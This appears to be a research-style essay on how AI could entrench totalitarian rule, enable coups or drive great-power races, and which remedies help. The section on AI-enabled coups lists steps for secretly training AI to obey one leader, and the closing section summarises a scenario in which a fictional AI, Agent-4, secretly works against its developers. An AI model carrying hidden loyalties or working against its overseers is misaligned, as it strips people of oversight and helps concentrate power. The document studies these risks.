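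A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but it misses out on foreign ideas and may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. Caplan concludes that a totalitarian world government would be the most stable kind, because there would be no freer country to envy or fall behind. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the regimes of the last century.

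Caplan admits he has very few cases, since the collapses of the Soviet bloc regimes were so interconnected that they count as roughly one. Economic trouble may also have mattered more than he allows. Soviet growth had been slowing for years before 1985, and the oil price fell by about half in 1986. Caplan also isn't entirely consistent about foreign contact. In his notes on Orwell's novel, Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club, Part 6*, he suggests that leaders who arrest people for knowing foreigners are paranoid, and that such contact doesn't seriously endanger the leaders.

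### What AI could change

Caplan didn't expect better surveillance to make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the Soviet Union after Stalin had kept its citizens in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw secret sceptics high in the party as the main danger to a regime, and thought it might need brain scans, genetic screening or a cure for ageing to remove that danger. Writing in 2008, he mentioned AI only in a footnote.

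With AI, a regime needs fewer people to watch its own officials. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16 million, and even they could not read everything. A language model could read every message a minister sends, compare it with what the minister wrote ten years ago and report signs of doubt. Careful sceptics would still hide their views, but they would also have trouble finding each other, so a reformer would struggle to gather the allies that Gorbachev needed.

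A ruler whose tax office, courts and police ran on AI would depend on the loyalty of far fewer people. The Soviet party, by contrast, had millions of members, partly because somebody had to run the factories, courts and police stations, and some of those members later wanted change.

AI could also help with succession. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that AI systems do not die, so a government could use them to keep an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia. If a dictator ordered an AI-run army to obey any successor who kept certain rules and to arrest any who broke them, a reformer who later came to power could not reform the country.

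A totalitarian government would find it harder to stop people comparing their country with freer rivals. If AI did most research and production, a closed country might keep up without sending scientists abroad or tolerating independent thinkers at home. But advanced chips depend on a long international supply chain, so a country that shut itself off would probably lose access to the best ones. Its officials might also envy the freedom of people in a neighbouring country, even if the two countries were equally rich.

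AI might also make dictators better informed. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to pass on bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. An AI system would not withhold bad news out of fear. But Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could instead confirm a regime's mistakes, because it learns from what frightened people write and from the regime's own categories. A dictator who dislikes a forecast can also have the system retrained.

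### The technical case for lock-in

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the much stronger claim in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve detailed values far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. They do not claim that anyone will build such institutions or preserve values in this way.

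The argument starts with storing the founders' aims. A written constitution leaves gaps that later judges fill in their own way. A digital record of those aims could be much fuller, and could include an AI system trained to answer new questions as the founders would have.

The record then has to survive. Suppose each stored digit has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a given year. If there are three copies that fail independently, and a majority vote each year repairs any copy that disagrees, the chance of losing the digit falls to about 0.03% a year. With eleven copies, it falls to about 1 in 2 billion a year. If the copies are kept far apart, the rest would also survive a fire or an earthquake that destroyed one of them.

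The institution also needs someone to carry out its aims. Human officials retire, and each new generation has to be persuaded to continue, whereas AGI systems could do all the work of governing and policing and be copied exactly onto new machines. Systems that learn from experience might still drift from their original aims, so the institution could regularly compare their decisions with those of a fresh copy from the archive and replace any system that had changed.

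The argument assumes that AGI is possible and that its builders can align it well enough that it pursues the recorded aims. If they fail to align it, the result is loss of control rather than rule by the founders. The argument also assumes that the institution has enough power to defeat every challenger. Finnveden and co-authors state this condition openly, describing a case in which most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

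The storage argument is strong, but storage preserves a founder's words better than their meaning. A founder who died in 2050 would have left no opinion about a situation that first arises in 2400. An archived system would have to guess, and eleven identical copies would all make the same guess, so a vote among them would not reveal a mistake. The institution might then persistently pursue a distorted version of the founder's aims, and the people living under it would be no better off.

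### How a small group could take power

Lock-in also requires somebody to gain that much power in the first place. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a few people could do it. They emphasise AI workforces that obey one leader, systems with the hidden loyalties described earlier, and exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at hacking, weapons design, strategy or persuasion. A coup that combined these might happen as follows:

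1. A company automates much of its own AI research and pulls ahead of its competitors. Only a handful of executives and officials can use its best systems without restrictions.
2. The government and the army adopt these systems to save money and to keep up with foreign rivals. AI takes over work that clerks, analysts and soldiers used to do.
3. The head of state, a general or a company executive makes sure that the systems obey them personally. They might do this openly, by demanding obedience to the president above the law, or by secretly altering the training.
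4. They use the systems to find and discredit opponents, and to plan around the courts and the legislature.
5. They seize power. Officials who would once have refused to help have already lost their jobs or have no control over the machines.

In an interview by Wiblin (2025), *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, Davidson distinguishes three routes to power: a coup that uses the existing armed forces, a coup by a private group that builds its own AI-controlled army, and a gradual takeover by an elected leader who uses AI to dismantle checks and balances.

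The private army seems the least likely of these, because it would require factories, land and many machines, all of which a government would have to overlook. The gradual route has the most precedent. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt observe in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments have ended more democracies than generals since the end of the Cold War.

The success of a military coup has usually depended on what officers expect each other to do. Naunihal Singh, who interviewed participants in Ghana's coups for *Seizing Power* (2014), found that most officers want to avoid a civil war and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable, often by broadcasting from the radio station. Each officer who hesitates gives the government time to recover. AI-controlled forces would not hesitate in this way, so a plotter who had already secured their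 obedience would face much less risk in the first few hours.

As long as armies need human soldiers, those soldiers remain an obstacle to anyone plotting to seize power. The United States has about 1.3 million people on active duty, who could still resist a plotter who controlled only a few thousand drones. The danger therefore depends on how much of the army AI runs, which outsiders can partly observe. The danger could become high sooner if AI controlled communications, because soldiers could then be prevented from contacting one another to organise resistance.

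A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *AI-enabled coups* links this danger to loss of control. Someone who relies on AI to seize power has to trust the AI and can't easily have people check it, since they would discover the plot. An attempted coup might therefore remove the supervision that would have caught a misaligned system.

The evidence for all of this is thin. *Here Are The Pathways* finds the threat convincing but says it has received "little empirical work". Laboratory experiments show that developers can give a model hidden instructions, but nobody has used AI to carry out a coup. The argument relies on the history of ordinary coups and the expectation that AI will replace the people who sometimes stopped them.

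### Why democracies might weaken first

A coup is easier in a country where few people can resist it. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that ruling elites often extended the vote because they feared revolution. In their account, the poor could threaten to revolt only at certain times, such as after a lost war, so an elite that only promised them money could break its promise once the danger had passed. Giving them the vote solved this commitment problem by making the promise harder to break.

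AI could weaken the threat behind that bargain. Workers gain little by striking if a machine can do their jobs, and a crowd is less likely to succeed against police who cannot change sides. People who already have the vote would keep it at first, but an elite that no longer feared them would have less reason to respect election results. This is one way the gradual loss of power that Kulveit and co-authors describe could end in dictatorship.

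Economic shocks can also lead voters to support extremists. For *Going to Extremes* (2016), Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied more than 800 elections in 20 advanced economies since 1870. They found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis, for example from 10% to 13%, with no comparable effect after ordinary recessions. Mass unemployment caused by AI might have political effects like those of a financial crisis, but the comparison is uncertain because the unemployment would have different causes and might come with rapid growth.

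Germany is the most alarming example. The Nazis' share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932, while the number of registered unemployed rose to about 6 million. The United States remained a democracy even though about a quarter of its workers were unemployed in 1933, but its institutions were older and it had not recently lost a war.

Wealth has also protected democracies. In *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Most countries that lead in AI development are far richer than that. But in nearly all rich countries in those decades, apart from the oil states, the people did valuable work. If AI made a country rich while most of its citizens had no work, wealth might no longer protect its democracy.

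### What surveillance has done in China

The best evidence that AI already helps an authoritarian government comes from *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They used news reports to identify 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and matched them with almost 3 million government contracts issued from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after an episode of unrest, local governments bought significantly more facial-recognition AI for their police, along with high-resolution cameras to supply it with images.

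It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that buy the most surveillance may also have the most protest. Beraja and co-authors got around this by using the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but is outside the police's control. Weather that favours protest was followed by more unrest in places that had bought little facial-recognition AI, but it had a weaker effect in places that had bought a lot.

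The companies benefited too. In the two years after winning a facial-recognition contract, a company produced about 49% more software products than before, including products for private customers. Spending on repression therefore helped to fund innovation, which gave the police better tools. This is evidence against the view that repression makes dictatorships fall behind in technology.

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they introduced digital surveillance systems. After introducing them, counties spent more on public security and less on public services, and arrested more political activists. Xu argues that a government that doesn't know who its enemies are has to keep everyone fairly content, but once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and spend less on the rest.

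Neither result shows that AI makes a regime last longer. News reports are an imperfect measure of protest, because better censorship would also reduce the number of protests that reporters hear about. Both studies also concern control of the public, and Caplan's account suggests that totalitarian regimes were already fairly good at that.

More recently, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked language models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics for *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026). The Chinese models refused to answer much more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. Omissions are harder to notice in a fluent answer than in a censored search engine, which at least shows users that results are missing.

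OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had banned accounts apparently linked to Chinese government bodies. One user had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare the travel of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, with police records. The request is evidence that officials want such tools, but it doesn't show that they built this one.

Surveillance also failed to prevent protests in November 2022, when crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against pandemic restrictions, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Police later traced participants through phone data and cameras. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks, although the spread of infection and the cost of lockdowns probably contributed to that decision too. Most of the protesters wanted to change the policy rather than the regime, so the episode is weak evidence about what would happen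 in a revolution.

### How war produces tyranny

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell described how prolonged danger of war could turn even a democracy into a military dictatorship. Bombers had made civilians targets, so everyone had to take part in defence. The government would direct labour, control prices and manage public opinion. Power would pass from businesspeople and politicians, whose skill is bargaining, to those he called specialists on violence. Lasswell offered this as a possibility to test against events, not a forecast.

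The First World War wrecked the Russian army and economy, which allowed the Bolsheviks to take power in 1917. They founded a secret police force within weeks and seized grain from peasants during the civil war that followed. In Italy, Mussolini recruited angry veterans and became prime minister in 1922. In Germany, Hitler blamed the defeat on traitors at home. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, his government obtained an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties and remained in force until 1945.

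Regimes that take power this way can be hard to remove. Levitsky and Way (2022) find that autocracies created by violent revolution are extraordinarily durable. The Soviet regime lasted 74 years and Mexico's lasted 85, while those in China, Cuba and Vietnam are still in power. A long and bloody struggle tends to leave a united leadership, a loyal army and no rival organisations. Stalin reportedly expected his colleagues to arrest him in 1941, after the Germans had overrun a vast area, but they did not. He later admitted that any other government would have collapsed after such losses.

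Caplan, following Orwell, adds that an outside enemy can keep a regime's supporters enthusiastic. John Alcorn, a reader of his blog, asked in Bet On It's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* why the successors of the first dictators so often lost their nerve if war is such a good excuse for repression. Stalin's successors had the Cold War as an excuse for four decades and still killed far fewer people than he had. An outside enemy seems to help a ruler who already wants to be brutal, but it doesn't seem to make later rulers want to be brutal too.

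Wartime powers also tend to outlast their purpose. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them until 1952, seven years after the war. A motorist, Clarence Willcock, had refused to show his to a policeman, and the judges who heard his appeal criticised the police practice of demanding them. The government abolished the cards because a court was free to object and ministers listened. An AI system that reads everyone's messages to find spies could outlast a war too, and it would cost little to keep running because it would need few human censors.

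War can also spread tyranny to other countries. After 1945, the Soviet Union established communist governments in most of the European countries its army had occupied. These governments depended on Soviet support to stay in power, and they fell in 1989 when Gorbachev declined to send troops to save them. An AI that ran an occupation according to a dead leader's instructions would not change the policy as Gorbachev did.

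The most dangerous victory would leave no independent rival, because officials could no longer compare their own system with another. Caplan thinks such comparisons weakened communist officials' faith. Clare put the chance of a permanent global regime after a great-power war at only 1 in 10,000, but he was considering wars in general. The chance would be higher after a war that one side won through a decisive advantage in AI.

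### Wars that widened rights

Many wars have also made people freer. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. German women gained the vote the same year. The Second World War destroyed the regimes of Hitler and Mussolini, and the American occupation left Japan a democracy.

Smaller wars have toppled dictators too. Argentina's generals lost the Falkland Islands to Britain in June 1982 and held free elections the next year. Portuguese officers tired of fighting in Africa overthrew their country's dictatorship in 1974. Tanzania removed Idi Amin from power in Uganda in 1979, and Vietnam drove out the Khmer Rouge, under whom about a quarter of Cambodians had died.

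Democracies can also remain democratic through a long military rivalry. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) examines why the Cold War did not turn the United States into the kind of country Lasswell feared. Friedberg concludes that Americans' suspicion of strong government, and institutions that gave opponents many chances to object, limited taxes, conscription and economic planning.

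In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), the sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed an explanation for why some wars widened rights. When a government needs a large share of its people to fight, they can demand something in return, and inequality tends to fall. Ordinary people have less leverage when a small professional force is enough. Britain's 1918 reform fits this fairly well, since denying the vote to millions of returning soldiers would have been awkward.

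If Andreski is right, a government that relies on AI-run drones and factories in war would face much less pressure to share power afterwards, because it would have few soldiers to reward and few workers who could strike. It would still have reasons to take emergency powers. Defeat could still bring down a dictator, as it did in Argentina, so AI would mainly weaken the benefits that people have gained from fighting on the winning side.

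### Fear of a tyrant's victory

Fear of a lasting tyranny can also cause races and wars. In 1939, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and fear of a Nazi bomb drove many of the scientists who joined the American project. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the project continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

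The historian Stephen Kotkin told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an autocratic regime must compete every day to survive. France can fall behind in technology without anyone calling its political system illegitimate, but a dictator who claims to make the country great risks his legitimacy by looking weak. Each side may therefore see its own effort as defensive.

An example with invented numbers shows what this fear can justify. Suppose a government thinks a hostile dictatorship has a 50% chance of winning an AI race if the government holds back, and a 30% chance if the government races. The government considers losing control of AI as bad as permanent tyranny, and racing would raise the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points. If the dictatorship's victory would certainly lead to permanent tyranny, racing reduces the risk of tyranny by 20 points, more than the 10 points of risk it adds.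 But if only one such victory in four would lead to permanent tyranny, racing reduces that risk by 5 points and adds more risk than it removes.

Racing is therefore worthwhile in this example only if a rival's victory would have more than a 50% chance of leading to lock-in. People who say that a democracy must win no matter what usually assume that this chance is close to 100%, and seldom argue for it. The same assumption makes the preventive war discussed earlier look reasonable.

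### How likely is a lasting global regime?

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His estimate depends almost entirely on political unification. He lowered it to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never falls, and raised it to 25% if only one country remains. These figures imply that he gave unification at most about a one-in-five chance.

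Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, but saw at least a modest chance that it would then become totalitarian. Nick Bostrom suggested to him that a country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to conquer the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible, because modern communications would prevent the country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. His view is supported by the fact that AI models are easy to copy or steal. But a rival with a stolen model may not have the chips to run it on the same scale, and if AI progress became much faster, a lead of a few months could matter more than it did in 2008.

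The length of time is another reason for doubt. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000. To have an even chance, it would need an annual risk below 0.07%, or about one collapse every 1,400 years. The revolutionary autocracies that Levitsky and Way count among the most durable have lasted less than a century. Finnveden and co-authors would reply that AGI could remove the causes of collapse, so the record of human governments is a poor guide. Both points are reasonable, but the second depends on AI systems that don't yet exist.

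*Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* argues that many people who fear such a state are picturing today's China with stronger AI, and that they misunderstand China. Over a century, the Communist Party has changed its policies more often and more radically than most liberal democracies have. This is a good argument that no particular set of policies would be permanent, but a weaker argument that a ruling party would eventually lose power, since flexibility may be what has kept the Communist Party in power.

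The same post argues that a population changes over many generations in ways its rulers did not choose. One reply on the *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?* page is that a world government might control who is born, or that a cure for ageing might let one dictator rule indefinitely. These technologies would defeat the objection if they worked, but each adds another condition for lock-in.

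A permanent global regime requires AGI, a reliable way to align it with the rulers, victory over every rival, and rulers who want to fix their aims forever. Defeating every rival is probably the hardest of these while several countries have nuclear weapons, but a tyranny confined to one large country would not need to do so. If AI let such a regime survive for two hundred years instead of seventy, it would not count as lock-in by Caplan's or Clare's measure, but more than a billion people could spend their whole lives under it.

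## Which remedies help with several risks, and which trade one for another

People who fear a lasting tyranny may want many governments and companies to have advanced AI, so that none can dominate the rest, while people who fear losing control of AI may want as few developers as possible, because any one of them could make the fatal mistake. Both groups could support an agreement to slow down. Martin warns that many AI risks call for measures that seem to contradict one another. For example, to stop a terrorist from making a biological weapon, police may need to monitor how people use AI, but a later government could use the same monitoring against its opponents.

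### The case for acting on shared drivers

A few reckless developers may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most are careful. AI Safety Fundamentals, a course on AI risk, says some developers might be reckless because they misjudge how safe a system is, expect the winner to take everything, or keep the profits while the whole world shares the danger. Most of these arguments apply to misuse and the erosion of values as well as to misaligned AI, so the course suggests that limiting competition is valuable in many scenarios. The argument doesn't assume that alignment is an extraordinarily hard technical problem.

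Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion by starting from the beliefs of people who want to race. The main reason to race for superintelligence is the belief that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, three dangers follow:

- Rivals have a reason to attack before the project is finished.
- The AI probably has to improve extremely fast, because rivals could otherwise keep up. Fast improvement leaves little time to work out how to control it.
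- The few people who run the project gain the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies.

A state has to avoid all three dangers to win the race. If it had an 80% chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all of them would be 51%. A perfect solution to the control problem would raise this to only 64%, because the other two dangers would remain. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would give such an advantage has less reason to fear these dangers, but also less reason to race.

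Acting on a shared driver can also make sense when nobody knows which outcome is most likely. Suppose a foundation can't decide between two sets of estimates. In the first, loss of control has a 10% chance, and war and totalitarian lock-in have a 2% chance each. In the second, lock-in has a 10% chance and the other two have 2% each. The foundation could fund alignment work that cuts the risk of loss of control by 30%, protection against coups that cuts the risk of lock-in by 30%, or work to curb the AI race that cuts all three risks by 15%. The table shows how many percentage points of risk each choice would remove, ignoring overlap between the risks.

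| Choice | If loss of control is likeliest | If lock-in is likeliest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment work only | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Half on alignment, half on protection against coups | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Effort against the race | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The effort against the race does equally well on both views, and so does splitting the money. The effort against the race comes out ahead only because it also reduces the risk of war. If it cut each risk by less than about 13%, it would do worse than the other choices. If the foundation were more than 62.5% sure that loss of control was the most likely outcome, it should pay for alignment work alone.

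### The case against

Relations between great powers are hard to change, and many people already work on them. The US State Department alone employs tens of thousands of people, so a charity that pays for a few more meetings between American and Chinese experts may change very little. Some parts of the field are less crowded, though. The MacArthur Foundation, once the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk, announced in 2021 that it would stop funding that work.

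The effects of such work are also hard to measure. An engineer can test whether a change makes a model deceive its users less often, but someone who organises a dialogue between two governments can't tell whether it prevented a war, so they may spend years on a method that doesn't work.

A targeted fix can be much cheaper, and one country can often carry it out alone. From the early 1960s, the United States fitted many of its nuclear weapons with electronic locks that open only with a code. The locks made unauthorised use less likely and did not require better relations with the Soviet Union.

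Acting on a shared driver is better if the driver causes much of the danger, extra effort can still change it, and the remedy doesn't create a new danger of similar size. The experts in the Delphi survey seemed to think competition could be changed, since they expected sensible measures to cut the risk of catastrophe from it by almost 60%. A targeted fix is better if most of the danger comes from one outcome, or if the fix will work even during a race. Alignment work has trouble meeting this second condition because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue, a safety test is of little use to a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop when its system fails the test.

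Other remedies fall between these extremes and need some cooperation but no general peace between rivals. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, argue that the United States and China aren't ready to slow down but still have much to discuss. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several largely independent kinds of cooperation, including work on safety techniques, preventing severe misuse and helping societies adapt to AI. A government that refuses one of these can still accept another.

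### Seven remedies compared

The table gives a rough judgement of how seven remedies would affect each catastrophe if governments and companies carried them out reasonably well.

| Remedy | Loss of control | Great-power war | Totalitarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety research shared between rivals** | Helps: the first to build superintelligence is more likely to know how to control it. | Helps slightly: experts on both sides stay in contact. | May harm: a dictator also wants AI that obeys. |
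| **Verified limits on computing power** | Helps: safety researchers get more time. | Unclear: inspections can reassure a rival or show it what to bomb. | Unclear: nobody can race ahead, but whoever enforces the limits gains power. |
| **Incident hotlines** | Helps slightly: other countries learn sooner that a system has escaped. | Helps: an accident is less likely to look like an attack. | Unclear: probably little effect. |
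| **Human control of nuclear launch** | Helps: a misaligned system cannot launch missiles by itself. | Helps: a person can question a false alarm. | Unclear: officers can refuse an order, but the decision may still belong to one leader. |
| **Outside audits** | Helps: auditors may catch dangers that a company missed or ignored. | Unclear: rivals may not trust the auditors. | Helps: auditors may find hidden loyalties. |
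| **Benefit sharing** | Helps: developers have less reason to rush. | Helps: losing the race is less frightening. | Unclear: the money may reach citizens or only their rulers. |
| **Limits on any one person's command over AI** | Unclear: more people can spot a fault, but they may take longer to agree on a shutdown. | Helps: one leader cannot start a war alone. | Helps: a plotter needs more accomplices. |

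Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other attempts at cooperation fail. A country that expects to lose the race still benefits if the winner knows how to control its AI. The Kennedy administration reasoned similarly when it publicly described the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would copy them.

Safety research can make AI more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings, which later turned language models into successful products. Governments may therefore be more willing to share ways of monitoring AI systems or testing them for deception than ways of training them.

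Hotlines work only if leaders have time to use them and are willing to answer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that faster military decisions could leave too little time for a call. A hotline is therefore more useful for a computer intrusion that lasts several days than for a drone clash that is over in minutes. Leaders may also refuse to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

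Human control of nuclear weapons can mean control by one person. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's approval. Keeping AI out of the decision would prevent a software error from starting a war, but preventing a reckless order would require a limit on the president's authority.

AI Safety Fundamentals notes that benefit sharing faces a commitment problem. A leading developer could make its promise to share more believable by sharing something now, such as part-ownership of the project or access to its current systems. Benefit sharing reduces the fear of losing the race, but a dictator who receives the payments could spend them on the police.

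### One project or several

If all the leading AI developers in the United States and its allies merged, they would no longer have to race each other. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research organisation Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether this would make the world safer. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

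Merging AI projects may help less than it seems to. Teams inside a merged project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition can also make AI safer, because rival companies examine each other's products for faults and some publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors.

A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling computing power might increase the West's lead and give it more time to pause before the most dangerous step. But China might merge its own projects in response, try harder to steal the Western models, or blockade Taiwan. A large government project might also be slower and less inventive than several companies. And if politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it hard to justify a pause even with a long lead.

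Security has a similar trade-off. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target. Katzke and Futerman add that gathering everything in a few secure places would make it easier for an enemy to destroy the project in one attack.

It is easier to predict that a single project would make tyranny more likely. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to discover that somebody had given the project's AI a secret loyalty, and there would be no competitors with a reason to expose it. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would also work more closely with the government.

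Lawmakers could require a merged project to sell access to its models and accept outside checks. Forethought doubts that such rules would be as reliable as competition. A company that refuses to sell its best product loses customers to its rivals, but a monopoly that has captured the government can change the rules.

Forethought's conclusion depends partly on its view that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10%. Suppose a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a tenth but add 3 percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship. If a takeover were 10% likely, the merger would remove only 1 point of risk while adding 3. At 50%, it would remove 5 points and be worthwhile. The two effects are equal at 30%, so people who disagree only about the chance of a takeover could reach opposite conclusions about a merger.

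How the projects are organised may matter more than how many there are. Forethought describes a merged project that would do only the first and most expensive stage of training and test the result for safety. It would have to share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could stay independent but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable system. Both designs limit racing without giving one organisation control of everything, although somebody would still have to stop the central organisation from exceeding its powers.

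### Spreading AI widely

Spreading advanced AI as widely as possible makes it harder for one group to dominate everyone else, but it lets more people make a catastrophic mistake. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single AI project, accepts that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards.

If each developer has a 2% chance of releasing a system that causes a catastrophe, the risk is 2% with one developer but 33% with 20 developers whose mistakes are independent. Rendall and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*, because the least cautious developer can decide the outcome for everyone. A monopoly would be as dangerous only if losing competition and outside scrutiny made it about 17 times as likely to fail as each of the 20 developers.

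Capabilities can spread quickly even without a policy of sharing them. About a year after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size, and about half a year after that, roughly six developers had such models. A government that wants to keep dangerous AI in a few hands may therefore have little time to act.

Selling access to a model is a compromise between keeping it secret and giving it away. Customers can use the model, but the developer can still cut off anyone who misuses it. Forethought suggests requiring a leading developer to offer cheap access to models close to its best. It also suggests making the leader sell rivals the weights of any model trained with less than a tenth of the effective computing power used to train its best one. Selling the weights would limit the leader's advantage more reliably, because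 the leader could not later cut its rivals off, but it also could not take the weights back from a rival that proved careless.

### A democratic lead

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still want democracies to win, because they fear what a dictatorship would do with superintelligence. In 2024, Dario Amodei argued that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they object that the race could destroy the democracy it is meant to protect, because a small group would develop superintelligence quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

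They also argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held. The first is that its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, but then they wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The second is that it hides its progress, which would be difficult because the project would use so much electricity and equipment. The third is that its rivals expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

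Fear of nuclear retaliation might also deter a rival, which would weaken the argument. Katzke and Futerman reply that a rival might still launch a limited cyber or conventional attack, betting that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

If a rival can steal American models, the United States gains less of a lead. But security strong enough to prevent the theft gives the rival more reason to use force.

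Katzke and Futerman use an example to show how racing can be rational for one country but bad for humanity. Suppose the American government thinks that building superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers as bad for the United States as losing control, even if China keeps control. The government therefore builds it, halving the danger to its own country. But if a Chinese project would also carry a 10% risk of losing control, the American decision raises humanity's risk of loss of control from 2% (a 20% chance of a 10% risk) to 10%.

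The example assumes that the only way to stop China is to build superintelligence first. Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement with inspections, and expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. This looks doubtful in 2026, because the companies with the most advanced models also sell them to ordinary businesses. Until inspectors can reliably tell the difference, a modest lead may be useful insurance, as long as rivals don't see it as the first step towards domination.

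### World government

A world government could end the anarchy that makes states race and fight, but no outside power could overthrow it if it became a tyranny. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Nick Bostrom compares inventing new technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are good or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear bombs need rare materials, but if anyone could have made one at home, cities might not have survived. Bostrom argues that a civilisation facing such a technology might need extremely effective policing to stop individuals from using it, and some form of global governance to stop states. He recognises that these powers could make a global tyranny possible.

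Bryan Caplan's estimates, described earlier, imply that uniting the world under one government, rather than keeping at least as many countries as today, would add about 25 percentage points to the chance of a lasting global tyranny. If that is right, and permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction, unification is worthwhile only if it reduces other existential risk by at least as much. Toby Ord puts all existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6, or about 17%, so even eliminating all of it would not be enough. However, Caplan's estimates cover a thousand years, and a black ball could be much more likely over that period than over a century.

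World government might also arise without anyone planning it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI could become one in practice. The project's board would decide what the AGI should obey. If the AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board might be able to disarm every other military and prevent anyone from building a rival system. The board could choose to give power back, but nobody could force it to.

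Forethought thinks this possibility makes several features of an AGI project more desirable, though it has not weighed them against every other consideration:

- **A coalition of democratic governments should run the project.** If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it.
- **The arrangement should be temporary.** Governments would negotiate a permanent one after a fixed number of years, when they understood the technology better.
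- **Each country should have a fixed share of the votes.** Otherwise a country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.
- **Countries outside the project should share the benefits and receive credible guarantees of their independence.** They would then have less reason to steal the AI or attack the project.

Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, is a precedent for the temporary arrangement. It began under interim agreements in 1964 and adopted permanent ones in the 1970s. But no member could use Intelsat's satellites to conquer the others. The leaders of an AGI project might have to give up far more power when their term ended, so outsiders would need some way to make them leave.

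### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, gives a detailed example of how avoiding one catastrophe can leave another possible. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. The safety team wants to stop using it, but the company's leaders fear losing the lead.

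After a whistleblower tells the press, the White House creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The White House is worried about both misaligned AI and the growing power of a private company. The story then branches.

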